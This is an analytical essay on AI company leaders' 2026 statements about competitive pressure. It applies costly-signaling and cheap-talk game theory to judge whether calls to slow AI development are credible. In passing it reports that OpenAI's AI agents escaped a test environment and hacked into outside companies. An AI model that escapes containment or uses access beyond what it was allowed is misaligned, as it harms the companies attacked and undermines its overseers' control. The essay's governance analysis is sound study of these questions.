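# When Public Admissions of Competitive Pressure by AI Leaders Are Costly Signals

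## What AI leaders have admitted about competition, and three ways to read it

An admission of competitive pressure is a public statement by a company's leader that rivalry makes the company act faster, or less cautiously, than it otherwise would. In 2026 several leaders of AI companies made such statements, and some added that they would welcome a slowdown if everyone joined it. Their companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with all three. Some listeners take the statements as a plea for governments to step in, while others think the speakers give up nothing by making them.

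### Three statements from 2026

On January 20, 2026, during the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported his answer as "I think so." Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes him at greater length, including his caveat that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

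Hassabis also shared a Davos stage with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis suggests that a "slightly slower pace" might help society get AI right, but would take coordination. Amodei thought AI might outdo people at everything within a year or two. Hassabis thought five to ten years more likely, and Amodei said he wished he had Hassabis's timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei he could slow down. Amodei answered that he couldn't, with "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" and no easy way to enforce a deal with them. But he said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out". At the end, one of the two men said that slower progress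 would be better for the world, and Beddoes replied that they could do something about that. The remark about slower progress appears under Hassabis's name in the Forum's machine transcript and under Amodei's in the one at Versolexis.

The following month, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "We're under an incredible amount of commercial pressure," and said Anthropic's safety work made it "even harder" (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported this as an admission that the company struggles to balance safety with profits, but the context makes it a weaker admission. Patel had just cited a study in which programmers felt faster with AI tools but got less done, and Amodei was arguing that a company under such pressure has no time to fool itself about productivity. He did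 not say that the pressure had led Anthropic to cut corners on safety.

Staff as well as leaders at the leading AI companies published the third statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies. They expect AI progress to accelerate once AI automates AI research, and they wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve without stopping development.

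Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the text as companies. Willison (2026) put the count at 1,324 by early August. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Amodei also signed, and is the only one of the first twenty signatories listed with the title of chief executive. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

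### What the statements contain

Most of these admissions combine two or more of four elements: a description of the race, a reason for the speaker's own conduct, a conditional pledge, and a request for rules. These elements deserve different amounts of trust.

The description is the least revealing. Hassabis told Chang that the industry was "ferociously competitive", perhaps more so than technology had ever been, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). That is probably true of the market, but a leader who wants to slow down and a leader who loves the race would both describe it this way, so a listener learns very little about Hassabis from the remark.

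A leader who cites the race as a reason for his own conduct also claims that his company would behave differently without it. Amodei has said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". Anthropic made a related argument in June 2026, saying that a pause by a single company would have limited impact and would mainly change who leads (The Irish Times, 2026).

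The reasons given for not slowing down don't quite match, since the obstacle was China at Davos and economic survival in the Patel interview. If Chinese competition keeps Anthropic from slowing down, tighter chip controls should free it to do so, but they won't if the obstacle is the need for revenue. Both pressures may well be real, but anyone predicting how Anthropic would respond to a change in export policy needs to know which one actually prevents it from slowing down.

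"Can't" is also too strong. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic spends somewhat less on computing than some of its rivals because a forecast that is off by one year could bankrupt it. So the company does hold back when the danger is to itself. Altman said OpenAI paused its model training after the July security breach. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented beside the employees' statement that no individual actor is "willing" to stop unilaterally, which is more accurate.

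A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if others do something first. Hassabis's "I think so" comes close to one, and supporters of a pause welcomed it as one. But Chang had asked whether he would *advocate* a pause. He did not say that Google DeepMind would stop training, how long it would stop, or what proof of other companies' restraint he would need. Amodei's remark about working things out with Hassabis has the advantage that a single government could meet its condition by banning chip sales, but he did not say exactly what the two would work out. The employees pledged nothing, and Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down at the moment.

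Both Axios and Transformer describe the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. That label doesn't strictly fit the pledges, because in a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by racing even after the others have stopped. A player who sincerely means "I will stop if you do" is instead in an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does but fears cooperating alone. Talk is more useful in an assurance game. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this kind of reason for signing, saying the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate.

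Requests for rules differ in how much they would bind the person making them. The employees asked for tools, which would restrict nobody until someone used them. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in the same month Hassabis proposed an industry-funded, federally overseen body to test models before release, with voluntary reviews that could become binding rules, and Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. A mandatory test could delay a product that Anthropic wants to sell.

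### What slowing down would cost, and who is listening

A frontier company has to commit to buying computing power a year or two before it can use it, based on a guess about future revenue. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of about $10 billion. If he assumed two more years of that growth and ordered $1 trillion of computing a year, he said, revenue of "only" $800 billion would bankrupt the company, and no hedge could prevent it.

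The actual commitments are smaller but still very large. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing. Anthropic's investor page reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times the figure a year earlier. At that rate, the computing bill equals about four years of revenue. During a long pause, Anthropic would still be paying for machines while rivals courted its customers and its new public shareholders watched. The share price Anthropic set for its IPO in November 2026 valued it at more than $1.4 trillion, according to a CNBC report relayed in the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. OpenAI has also filed confidentially to go public, likely in 2027.

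Google DeepMind is in a different position because its parent company has other large businesses. It would lose market share if it paused, but a pause would not threaten its existence. Google also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing, so Google would lose some money if Anthropic slowed down. The same statement about slowing down therefore puts different amounts of money at stake for different companies.

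Several audiences hear that sentence at once:

- Governments can act on it. A week after the employees' statement, Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*, a US congressman's press release, endorsed it and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". The Trump administration had by then already suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks and forced OpenAI to delay a full release.
- Rivals want to know whether a company that slowed would have company.
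- Investors want growth. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public mission, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock for that reason.
- Staff can sign petitions, and can leave.
- The public decides whom to blame if something goes wrong.

A leader's public promise to slow down may alarm shareholders even as it reassures voters, and the leader can't choose which group hears it.

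### Cheap talk, reputational hedge, or invitation

A signal is an observable act or statement from which others infer something hidden, such as the sender's intentions. Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make, binds no one and leaves nothing to check. Listeners can still learn from it when they and the speaker want the same thing. A costly signal is one that an insincere sender would find too expensive to copy. A roofer's ten-year guarantee is an example, because it costs little if the roofs hold and a great deal if they leak. Customers learn nothing about a roofer's honesty from an expensive new van if dishonest roofers can afford one too.

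The three statements can be read as cheap talk because none came with a guarantee. Robert Wright, who writes Nonzero, called Hassabis's answer "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other players to agree to a pause soon. Wright did not conclude that Hassabis was lying, and trusted him more than the other leaders because Hassabis had wanted international cooperation on AI for years. But he thought this answer added little. AI companies have also gone back on statements that sounded firmer. Altman said in 2024 that putting advertisements in AI was "uniquely unsettling to me", and OpenAI announced them for ChatGPT in January 2026. Anthropic has dropped a commitment to pause from its safety policy.

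On a second reading, the admission is a reputational hedge. The leader can say he acted responsibly if AI goes well, or that he warned everyone and the race was to blame if it goes badly. The hedge still carries risks for him, however. In August 2026 Amodei had to answer a critic who blamed his warnings for turning the public against AI. According to Fortune (2026), he replied that the public's view came mainly from "a crisis of trust", and that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. A leader who cared only about his image might have found a safer way to protect it, though warnings could damage the industry's reputation and still improve his own.

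The third reading is that the leaders mean what they say and are inviting binding oversight, with rules that an outside body can enforce whether or not the company still agrees. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim interpreted the Davos remarks this way, describing the executives as "crying out for someone — anyone — to step in and help them". Experts explained the July statement to Nolan in similar terms. They said a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, so the companies want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to it.

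All three readings fit the words equally well. They come apart over what the speaker does next.

| What happens next | Cheap talk | Reputational hedge | Invitation to binding oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A government proposes an enforceable rule that would delay the company's releases | The company lobbies as it would have done had its leader admitted nothing | It praises the aim and asks for changes that remove the delay | It backs the rule and accepts the delay |
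| A major rival slows down | It carries on | It points to others who are still racing | It slows too, or names the remaining condition |
| One of its models does serious harm | Its leaders don't mention the earlier statement | They cite it as a warning they gave | They press again for the same specific powers |
| Outsiders ask to inspect its safety work | It agrees if inspection is cheap | It agrees on terms it can withdraw | It agrees on terms it cannot withdraw |

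Timing doesn't clearly separate the readings. The July statement followed a frightening security breach, which is when a company most needs a hedge and also when sincere people are most alarmed. The number of leaders who speak up doesn't settle the question either. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described the four biggest laboratories endorsing a slower pace within nine hours of one another that September. A leader who kept quiet that day would have stood out, whatever he intended.

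A better test, which listeners can apply before any law reaches a vote, is whether the rules a leader asks for are as strong as the danger he describes. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* applied this test to Amodei. He expected powerful AI within a year or two, yet wanted lawmakers to begin with transparency rules and add binding ones once they had evidence. California's transparency law, SB 53, had passed almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, so on his own timeline the binding rules would come too late. Amodei favored going step by step because he thought overly prescriptive laws can turn into "safety theater". This is a serious concern, since legislators find it hard to undo a bad rule. The mandatory testing he called for in July 2026 comes closer to matching his warnings.

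## What makes a statement a costly signal

Someone listening to the head of an AI company has much the same problem as an employer hiring a stranger. The employer can't see how productive an applicant will be, and asking doesn't help much because every applicant will claim to be good. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when the employer can learn this from the applicant's education instead. The same reasoning shows which acts can back up an admission of competitive pressure.

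### Spence's job market

Suppose job applicants fall into two groups. A Group I worker is worth 1 to the employer and a Group II worker is worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a Group I member y, in money and effort, but costs a Group II member only y/2. In this example education teaches nothing useful for the job.

The employer guesses that anyone with at least y* units of education belongs to Group II, so he pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. Applicants will then get either no education or exactly y* units, because anything in between or beyond that earns nothing extra. A Group I member nets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so he skips it if y* is above 1. A Group II member nets 1 without it and 2 − y*/2 with it, so he gets it if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and each year's hiring confirms the employer's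 guess.

This works only because education costs the better workers less. If it cost both groups the same, then whenever one group found it worth getting, the other would too. The employer might still require a degree. If he assumes that anyone without one is from Group I, everyone may get one, so the signals pool and he learns nothing. Spence pointed out that such requirements can last indefinitely even though they "convey no information".

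The size of the signal also matters. If applicants could get only one unit of education or three, one unit wouldn't deter Group I and three would deter even Group II, so education couldn't separate the groups even though it costs Group II less.

Spence deliberately left reputation out. Job seekers are in the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so the cost of the signal has to make them credible, as reputation does for more prominent people. The heads of AI companies are prominent and speak to the same listeners repeatedly, so if anything keeps them honest, part of the reason will be the prospect of being disbelieved next time.

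### Two kinds of AI company

Two kinds of company can take the place of the applicants. A sincere company would accept limits that bind everyone, itself included, while an insincere one says it would but would resist the limits when they came. Either gains a benefit B if listeners believe it is sincere, perhaps easier recruiting or more patience from governments after an accident. An act separates the two if it costs the sincere company at most B and the insincere company more than B.

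Let B be 10, and take three acts with invented costs:

| Act | Cost to the sincere company | Cost to the insincere company | Who does it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Making a plain statement | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Delaying a release | 8 | 8 | Both |
| Admitting outside inspectors | 4 | 15 | Only the sincere company |

The sincere company loses more from the delay than from any other option here, yet listeners learn no more from it than from the free statement. It loses half as much by admitting inspectors, and doing so shows listeners that it is sincere. Both companies would lose some staff time and secrecy to the inspectors, but the insincere company would also lose the freedom to cut corners unseen, which it wanted to keep.

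Real delays may separate sincere companies from insincere ones better than the delay in the table does. Suppose that each month of delay costs any company 8 in lost sales, but the sincere company gets back 3 because it wanted the time for safety testing. One month then costs the sincere company 5 and the insincere company 8, and both still find the delay worth making. Two months cost them 10 and 16, and only the sincere company waits that long. A delay can therefore separate the companies if it is long enough, just as Spence's education requirement has to exceed 1. But if both companies lose the same amount each month, no length will separate them, since the insincere company can afford any delay that the sincere one can.

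A delay can also sort companies by the wrong trait. Spence noted that the cost of a signal may vary with one kind of ability and not with another. Google DeepMind can afford a pause better than Anthropic can, so ranking companies by how long they paused would partly rank them by wealth. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. A company with no interest in limits might also have waited after seeing the same test results, for fear of a scandal, so the delay may reveal little about OpenAI's attitude to limits.

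The table rests on another generous assumption, that listeners give full credit for a delay even when both kinds of company make it. Listeners who realize that both kinds delay will give less. If the benefit is proportional to their belief, and they think there's a 30 percent chance that a given company is sincere, a delay that both kinds make is worth only 3. Neither kind would accept a cost of 8 for that. Similarly, people in Spence's model keep getting an uninformative degree only while its cost is low enough. So when every company follows a safety practice without complaint, the practice probably either costs them little or is useful to them in itself.

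### How far a statement should move a listener

Some sincere leaders say nothing and many insincere ones speak up, so a public admission doesn't fully separate the two groups. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the amount by which an admission should change the estimated probability that a leader is sincere.

Suppose a listener thinks 300 of 1,000 leaders are sincere. Suppose also that 90 percent of the sincere leaders and 60 percent of the insincere ones publicly admit to competitive pressure. Then 270 sincere leaders and 420 insincere ones make the admission. The chance that a leader who makes it is sincere is 270/690, or about 39 percent, up from 30 percent.

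The statement is therefore only weak evidence that a leader is sincere. Silence would be stronger evidence that a leader is insincere. Only 30 sincere leaders keep quiet, compared with 280 insincere ones, so a silent leader has about a 0.10 chance of being sincere. When most people are expected to speak, a listener learns mainly from those who don't. If every leader made the admission, the probability that a leader who made it was sincere would return to 0.3.

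The statement affects the listener's estimate only through the ratio of the two percentages, which here is 90 to 60, or 1.5. If 80 percent of sincere companies and 5 percent of insincere ones admitted inspectors, the ratio would be 16, and the same listener would raise their estimate that the company is sincere from 0.3 to about 0.87.

Repeating an admission adds very little evidence. A leader who made it in January will probably make it again in June whatever he intends, so a listener who multiplied the odds by 1.5 each time would be counting the same evidence twice.

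### Sinking costs and tying hands

Spence's applicants incur the cost of their signal before anyone hires them. Governments often arrange instead to suffer later if they break their word. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished these two methods in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilizing troops, or tie his hands by making a public commitment that exposes him to audience costs, the penalty that voters and others impose on a leader who backs down.

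A sunk-cost signal is evidence about the sender's motives, but it leaves the sender as free as before, because the money is gone either way. A hands-tying signal changes what the sender will later want to do. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats this as the difference between signaling and commitment. A company that has given a large sum to outside safety research has sunk a cost. It would tie its hands by signing a contract to forfeit the same sum if it trains a model above an agreed size.

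Sinking costs can fail as a signal when an insincere sender gains more from being believed than a sincere one does. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They concluded that sunk costs would work poorly, because an aggressive state could exploit its advantage once it was trusted, and so would accept any cost that a restrained state would. In the company example, both kinds of company gained 10 from being believed. Suppose instead that the insincere company gains 20, because it can use the trust to delay regulation and then race ahead. It will now admit the inspectors at a cost of 15, so admitting them no longer separates the two companies. For a signal to separate them, the sincere company's cost must not exceed its own benefit, and the insincere company's cost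 must exceed *its* own benefit.

The problem is milder for companies than for states because courts and regulators can hold a company accountable if it abuses trust. If a state had gained a decisive military advantage, there might be no one able to do the same.

Fearon's methods differ in when the sender pays and in whether the payment depends on what the sender does next. Kai Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these are two separate questions, which makes four combinations where Fearon had described two. The company examples in this table are hypothetical:

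| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | A company's version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Giving money to outside safety research |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, keeping the promise recovers some of it | Building the testing systems that a proposed law would require |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Taking on years of payments for outside evaluators |
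| Tied-hands costs | Later | Yes, only a broken promise costs anything | Agreeing to forfeit money if it exceeds a training limit |

Quek's example of a reducible cost is a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters are expensive, but they make a war less costly for that government, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. Packing your bags before threatening to move out works the same way. For an AI company, early spending on the systems a law would demand pays off if the law passes. A company that planned to kill the law would be wasting its money, which makes this one of the more promising signals of willingness to be regulated. (It would be less promising if the company needed the systems anyway.)

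The United States pays sunk costs when it builds a nuclear base abroad and installment costs when it maintains the base. Some installments are unavoidable, but the sender can stop paying others, which limits what they signal. A company that invites evaluators in for three years but can send them home after three weeks has shown only that it is willing to host them for three weeks. Quek's remedy is to add something that ties the sender's hands, which for a company could be a contract it can't cancel alone.

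Most real acts mix the four. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argued that even mobilizing troops is a mixed case, because the government pays for it whatever happens and it also improves the odds of winning, which makes fighting more attractive. When a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands, the models rule out bluffing in equilibrium, when everyone is responding as well as they can to everyone else. In Slantchev's model, where one act does both, bluffing becomes possible. So an expensive act that also improves the company's own position needs more scrutiny. A long testing period, for example, might be restraint, but it might also be how the company gets a better product.

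### Detection, penalties and verification

A hands-tying promise costs an insincere company only if someone catches it. Its expected cost is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty.

Suppose the benefit of being believed is still 10 and the penalty for a detected breach is 30. If outsiders have a 0.2 chance of detecting a breach, the expected penalty is 6, so an insincere company that makes the promise and plans to break it comes out 4 ahead on average. If the chance is 0.5, the expected penalty is 15 and the promise isn't worth faking. Faking it is worthwhile only when the chance of detection is below one in three.

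Governments could also raise the penalty. At a detection rate of 0.2, it would have to exceed 50, and it would have to reach 75 to deter as strongly as better inspection does. At a detection rate of zero, no penalty is large enough. This is why verification matters so much to anyone who wants to believe a company's promises, and why the exact wording matters too. A company could be caught breaking a promise to train no model above a stated amount of computation before July, but nobody could catch it breaking a promise to slow down "if things become dangerous".

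Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, compares vague terms to vague weights. Customers soon catch a vendor who sells two kilograms of rice as five, but a vendor who sells by the "bushel" can make the bushel a little smaller every year. Words like "safe" and "responsible" are more like bushels than kilograms, because a company can gradually weaken what it means by them.

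Inspectors can also wrongly report a breach by a sincere company that keeps its word. If they do this one time in ten, the promise costs the company 3 on average, when it should cost nothing. If they did it more than a third of the time, even a sincere company would refuse to sign. A company that objects to a particular inspection scheme may therefore have an honest reason.

According to Patell and Guest, detecting a breach requires outsiders to confirm both that the AI systems they know about are as described and that there aren't any others. Someone checking a company's promise to pause would have to do both. Inspecting declared training runs is easier than ruling out undeclared ones, which could require tracking large amounts of computing power, and the tools for that are still immature.

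The penalty depends on someone wanting to impose it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their government for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if the country gained by it. Shareholders may similarly be pleased if a company breaks a promise to slow down and earns more as a result. The punishment would then have to come from courts, regulators, customers or staff.

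Even a penalty that works today may fail later. Breaking the promise might be worth 10 to a company now and 100 once it has a system far ahead of its rivals'. A penalty of 30 could deter the company now but not then, even if detection were certain. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the sender's aims change because new people take over or the same people come to want different things. If a chief executive makes a sincere sacrifice but loses the job a year later, listeners will have learned about someone who no longer runs the company.

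### When free talk informs

A free statement can inform listeners when their interests partly coincide with the speaker's. It has looked worthless so far because of the assumption that the insincere company wants listeners to believe something false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose action affects them both. They showed that the sender will report only which of several ranges his information falls in, rather than exactly what he knows. Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired mistakes in the proof in a *Corrigendum*, but the theorem was correct.

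Suppose, for example, that a company knows how dangerous its next model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the government considers every level equally likely. The government wants restrictions to match the danger. The company also wants them to rise with the danger, but always prefers them 0.1 lower than the government does.

Exact reports of the danger level can't last. If the government believed them, the company would understate each one by 0.1, and the government would soon learn to add it back. Reports limited to "dangerous" or "not very dangerous" can last, because the only possible lie is a large one. Suppose the company says "dangerous" when the level is above 0.7. The government then sets restrictions at 0.85, the middle of the upper range, when it hears "dangerous" and at 0.35 when it hears "not very dangerous". At a danger level of exactly 0.7, the company wants restrictions at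 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to change the threshold. Above 0.7 it prefers the stricter response, and below 0.7 the looser one, so it tells the truth in both cases without a costly signal.

When the gap between what the two sides want is 0.1, they can sustain at most two ranges. With a gap of 0.02 they can sustain up to five, and with a gap of 0.25 talk conveys nothing. More generally, Crawford and Sobel found that communication becomes more informative, in this sense, as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

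The direction of the gap also matters. The company above wants looser rules than the government does, so it raises the alarm sparingly, and the government responds strongly. If it instead wanted rules 0.1 *stricter* than the government does, perhaps because they would burden its smaller competitors more, the line would fall to 0.3, the company would call most of its models dangerous, and the government would respond to the alarm with rules of only 0.65. People who argue over whether AI leaders' warnings are sincere are often disagreeing about the direction of this gap. Critics who think that talk of danger helps sell the product, or that regulation would help the company, will discount the warning. Someone who thinks the warning mostly invites unwelcome rules should give it more weight.

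None of this guarantees useful talk. If the government ignores everything the company says, the company has no reason to choose its words carefully, and the government is then right to ignore what it says.

Most public statements by AI companies fall somewhere between cheap talk and proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into two camps. In one, which includes Crawford and Sobel's model, a speaker can say anything at no cost. In the other, a speaker can withhold information but can't lie, because others can verify whatever is disclosed. The paper studies the middle ground, where a speaker can lie, but at a cost. A leader's remark on a podcast is close to cheap talk, and a published test result that outsiders can reproduce is close to proof. If a company could easily publish such a result but doesn't, its silence is also evidence.

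### Honest signals can be cheap

Biologists faced the same puzzle with animals, such as why a lion should believe a gazelle. Waste isn't essential to a reliable signal, though the handicap principle, a well-known answer to the puzzle, holds that signals are reliable because they are wasteful. The condition in the company example sets a maximum on what the signal costs the sincere company but no minimum, so that cost could be zero as long as faking is costly.

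The hands-tying promise is an example of this. With a detection rate of 0.5 and a penalty of 30, the insincere company doesn't make the promise, the sincere company makes it and keeps it, and no one incurs the penalty. An observer who added up what honest companies had visibly sacrificed would get zero and might dismiss the promise as cheap talk. Whether a signal is costly depends on what a sender who didn't mean it would lose by sending it.

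Gazelles that see a predator sometimes leap high into the air, a display called stotting that slow gazelles can't do well. Rosenstock, drawing on work by Huttegger and colleagues, notes that the leap uses energy, but that a gazelle needs bursts of speed and agility to escape predators anyway. Poisonous frogs advertise themselves with bright colors, but harmless frogs copy them, which makes the warning less reliable. The line between a signal that is costly and one that is hard to fake isn't sharp. In a model that Rosenstock built with Cailin O'Connor, players who had let a partner down could apologize. Cooperation survived if apologies were either costly or hard to fake, provided that the players kept meeting and some were willing to accept apologies.

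For an AI company, the equivalent of stotting would be something that a careful developer can do easily. A developer that already keeps a thorough log of safety incidents can show it to outsiders with little difficulty, but one that has no log, or has one with a lot to hide, can't.

### The company cases in *Decoding Intentions*

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied Quek's four mechanisms to AI in an October 2023 paper, *Decoding Intentions*. Its examples include public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, accounting tools for data center chips as installment costs, and investment in models whose workings people can interpret as a reducible cost.

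The paper defines costly signals as statements or actions that hurt the sender if it backs down. That describes tied hands well, but it leaves out costs that the sender bears in any case, and it doesn't address whether those costs would be higher for an insincere sender. These omissions weaken some of the examples. A public commitment to test models ties a company's hands only if outsiders can tell whether the tests took place. Licensing requirements, which the paper also counts as sunk costs, would reveal little about a company once they were law, because every company would have to comply. A listener would learn more from whether the company had supported them beforehand.

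One of its three case studies concerns companies and compares two decisions. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published a system card, a document describing the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers liked the card, but according to the paper it worked less well as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a modest research preview, but it set off a rush among competitors, and Google created a fast track through its internal reviews. The ChatGPT release was a much stronger signal to people judging OpenAI than the system card, even though OpenAI hadn't meant it as one.

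Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable one. According to the paper, as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Anthropic was showing its willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting". The paper counts the revenue Anthropic might have earned in the meantime as an installment cost.

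Any company would have lost revenue by waiting, so the loss alone doesn't show that Anthropic was sincere. But Anthropic was a small company with few people watching, and it could expect little credit for holding back a product. An insincere company would have had no reason to give up even modest revenue for so little benefit. That counts in Anthropic's favor, unless it had some ordinary business reason to wait. However, Anthropic stopped waiting once a rival had released a chatbot. A sincere company under pressure would have done that, but so would a company that had been waiting to see whether chatbots would sell.

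Helen Toner, who co-wrote the comparison in *Decoding Intentions*, sat on OpenAI's board, and Axios (2023) noted reports that the paper was one source of tension between the board and Sam Altman before the board dismissed him that November. The Decoder, citing *The New Yorker*, wrote that Altman had tried to turn other directors against Toner; Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulation. He returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. Praise for a rival is more believable from a company's own director than from the rival's investors, because the director has more to lose. Toner may not have meant the comparison to signal anything about OpenAI, and CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that "not all signals are intentional". The summary adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, which is a reason to be careful when applying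 a theory based on troop movements to companies.

### Looking beyond stated commitments

Rosenstock goes further than CSET and argues that explicit commitments to behave ethically signal ethical intent only if companies that make them reliably behave differently from companies that don't. The people who write a company's principles may be sincere, but the document may still be useless for predicting what the company will do, because other people and other pressures decide that. Likewise, a listener can be quite sure that a chief executive's admission is sincere and still be unsure what the company will do.

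Rosenstock therefore suggests that asking how to make commitments credible may be the wrong question. It gives every company an incentive to seek the benefits of promising without following through, and leaves outsiders to design penalties that prevent this. Outsiders could instead assess a company's trustworthiness more generally, from whatever it visibly does in the course of its business. Rosenstock borrows an account from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which a trustworthy party is competent at the task and treats the fact that others are counting on it as a strong reason to do what they expect. Competence is fairly easy to check, but it is much harder to observe whether a company considers other people's reliance when making decisions, and Rosenstock offers no ready measure of this.

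A company's record is the most obvious substitute. Spence distinguished signals, which a person can alter, from indices, such as a past record, which they can't. Whether a company kept its earlier promises is an index, and it's informative because no new statement can change it. It is less informative if the company's leaders or finances have since changed.

Any signal can also become unreliable. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If governments began to reward companies simply for admitting inspectors, insincere companies would look for inspectors who asked few questions. The cost of 15 that had deterred them would fall, and once it was below 10 they would admit inspectors too.

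## Offers to slow down if rivals do, and statements heard by several audiences

A company that offers to slow down if its rivals do is claiming that it would rather slow down with them than race ahead while they hold back. A company that would rather race ahead can make the same offer. The two kinds of company may differ in only one payoff.

### Two versions of the race

Companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. In every cell below, A's payoff comes first. In one version, a company that races while its rival slows down captures the market and gets 5:

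| | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better by 1 either way, so A has no reason to slow down even if it believes everything B promises. Both race and get 1, although each would get 4 if both slowed.

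Now let racing against a slower rival pay 3 instead of 5, perhaps because a lone racer could still cause an accident that ruins both companies:

| | B slows | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, and A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. If B will slow with probability p, then slowing earns A an average of 4p, while racing earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Slowing is therefore better only when p is above 0.5. If A thinks B is 40 percent likely to slow, for example, racing earns 1.8 on average and slowing earns 1.6. So a leader who thinks his rival will probably race can sensibly race too, while truthfully saying he would rather not.

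Which table applies depends largely on how dangerous the technology is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from the Davos answers and models two companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further development, each company keeps going whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. A leader who says he would stop if the others did is therefore also implying, sincerely or not, that he thinks the risk is high.

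### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that promises shouldn't help even in an assurance game. A company that has already decided to race gets 3 if its rival slows and only 1 if its rival races. It wants the rival to slow, so it will promise to slow down too, just as a sincere company would. Aumann concluded that such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this conjecture in the laboratory.

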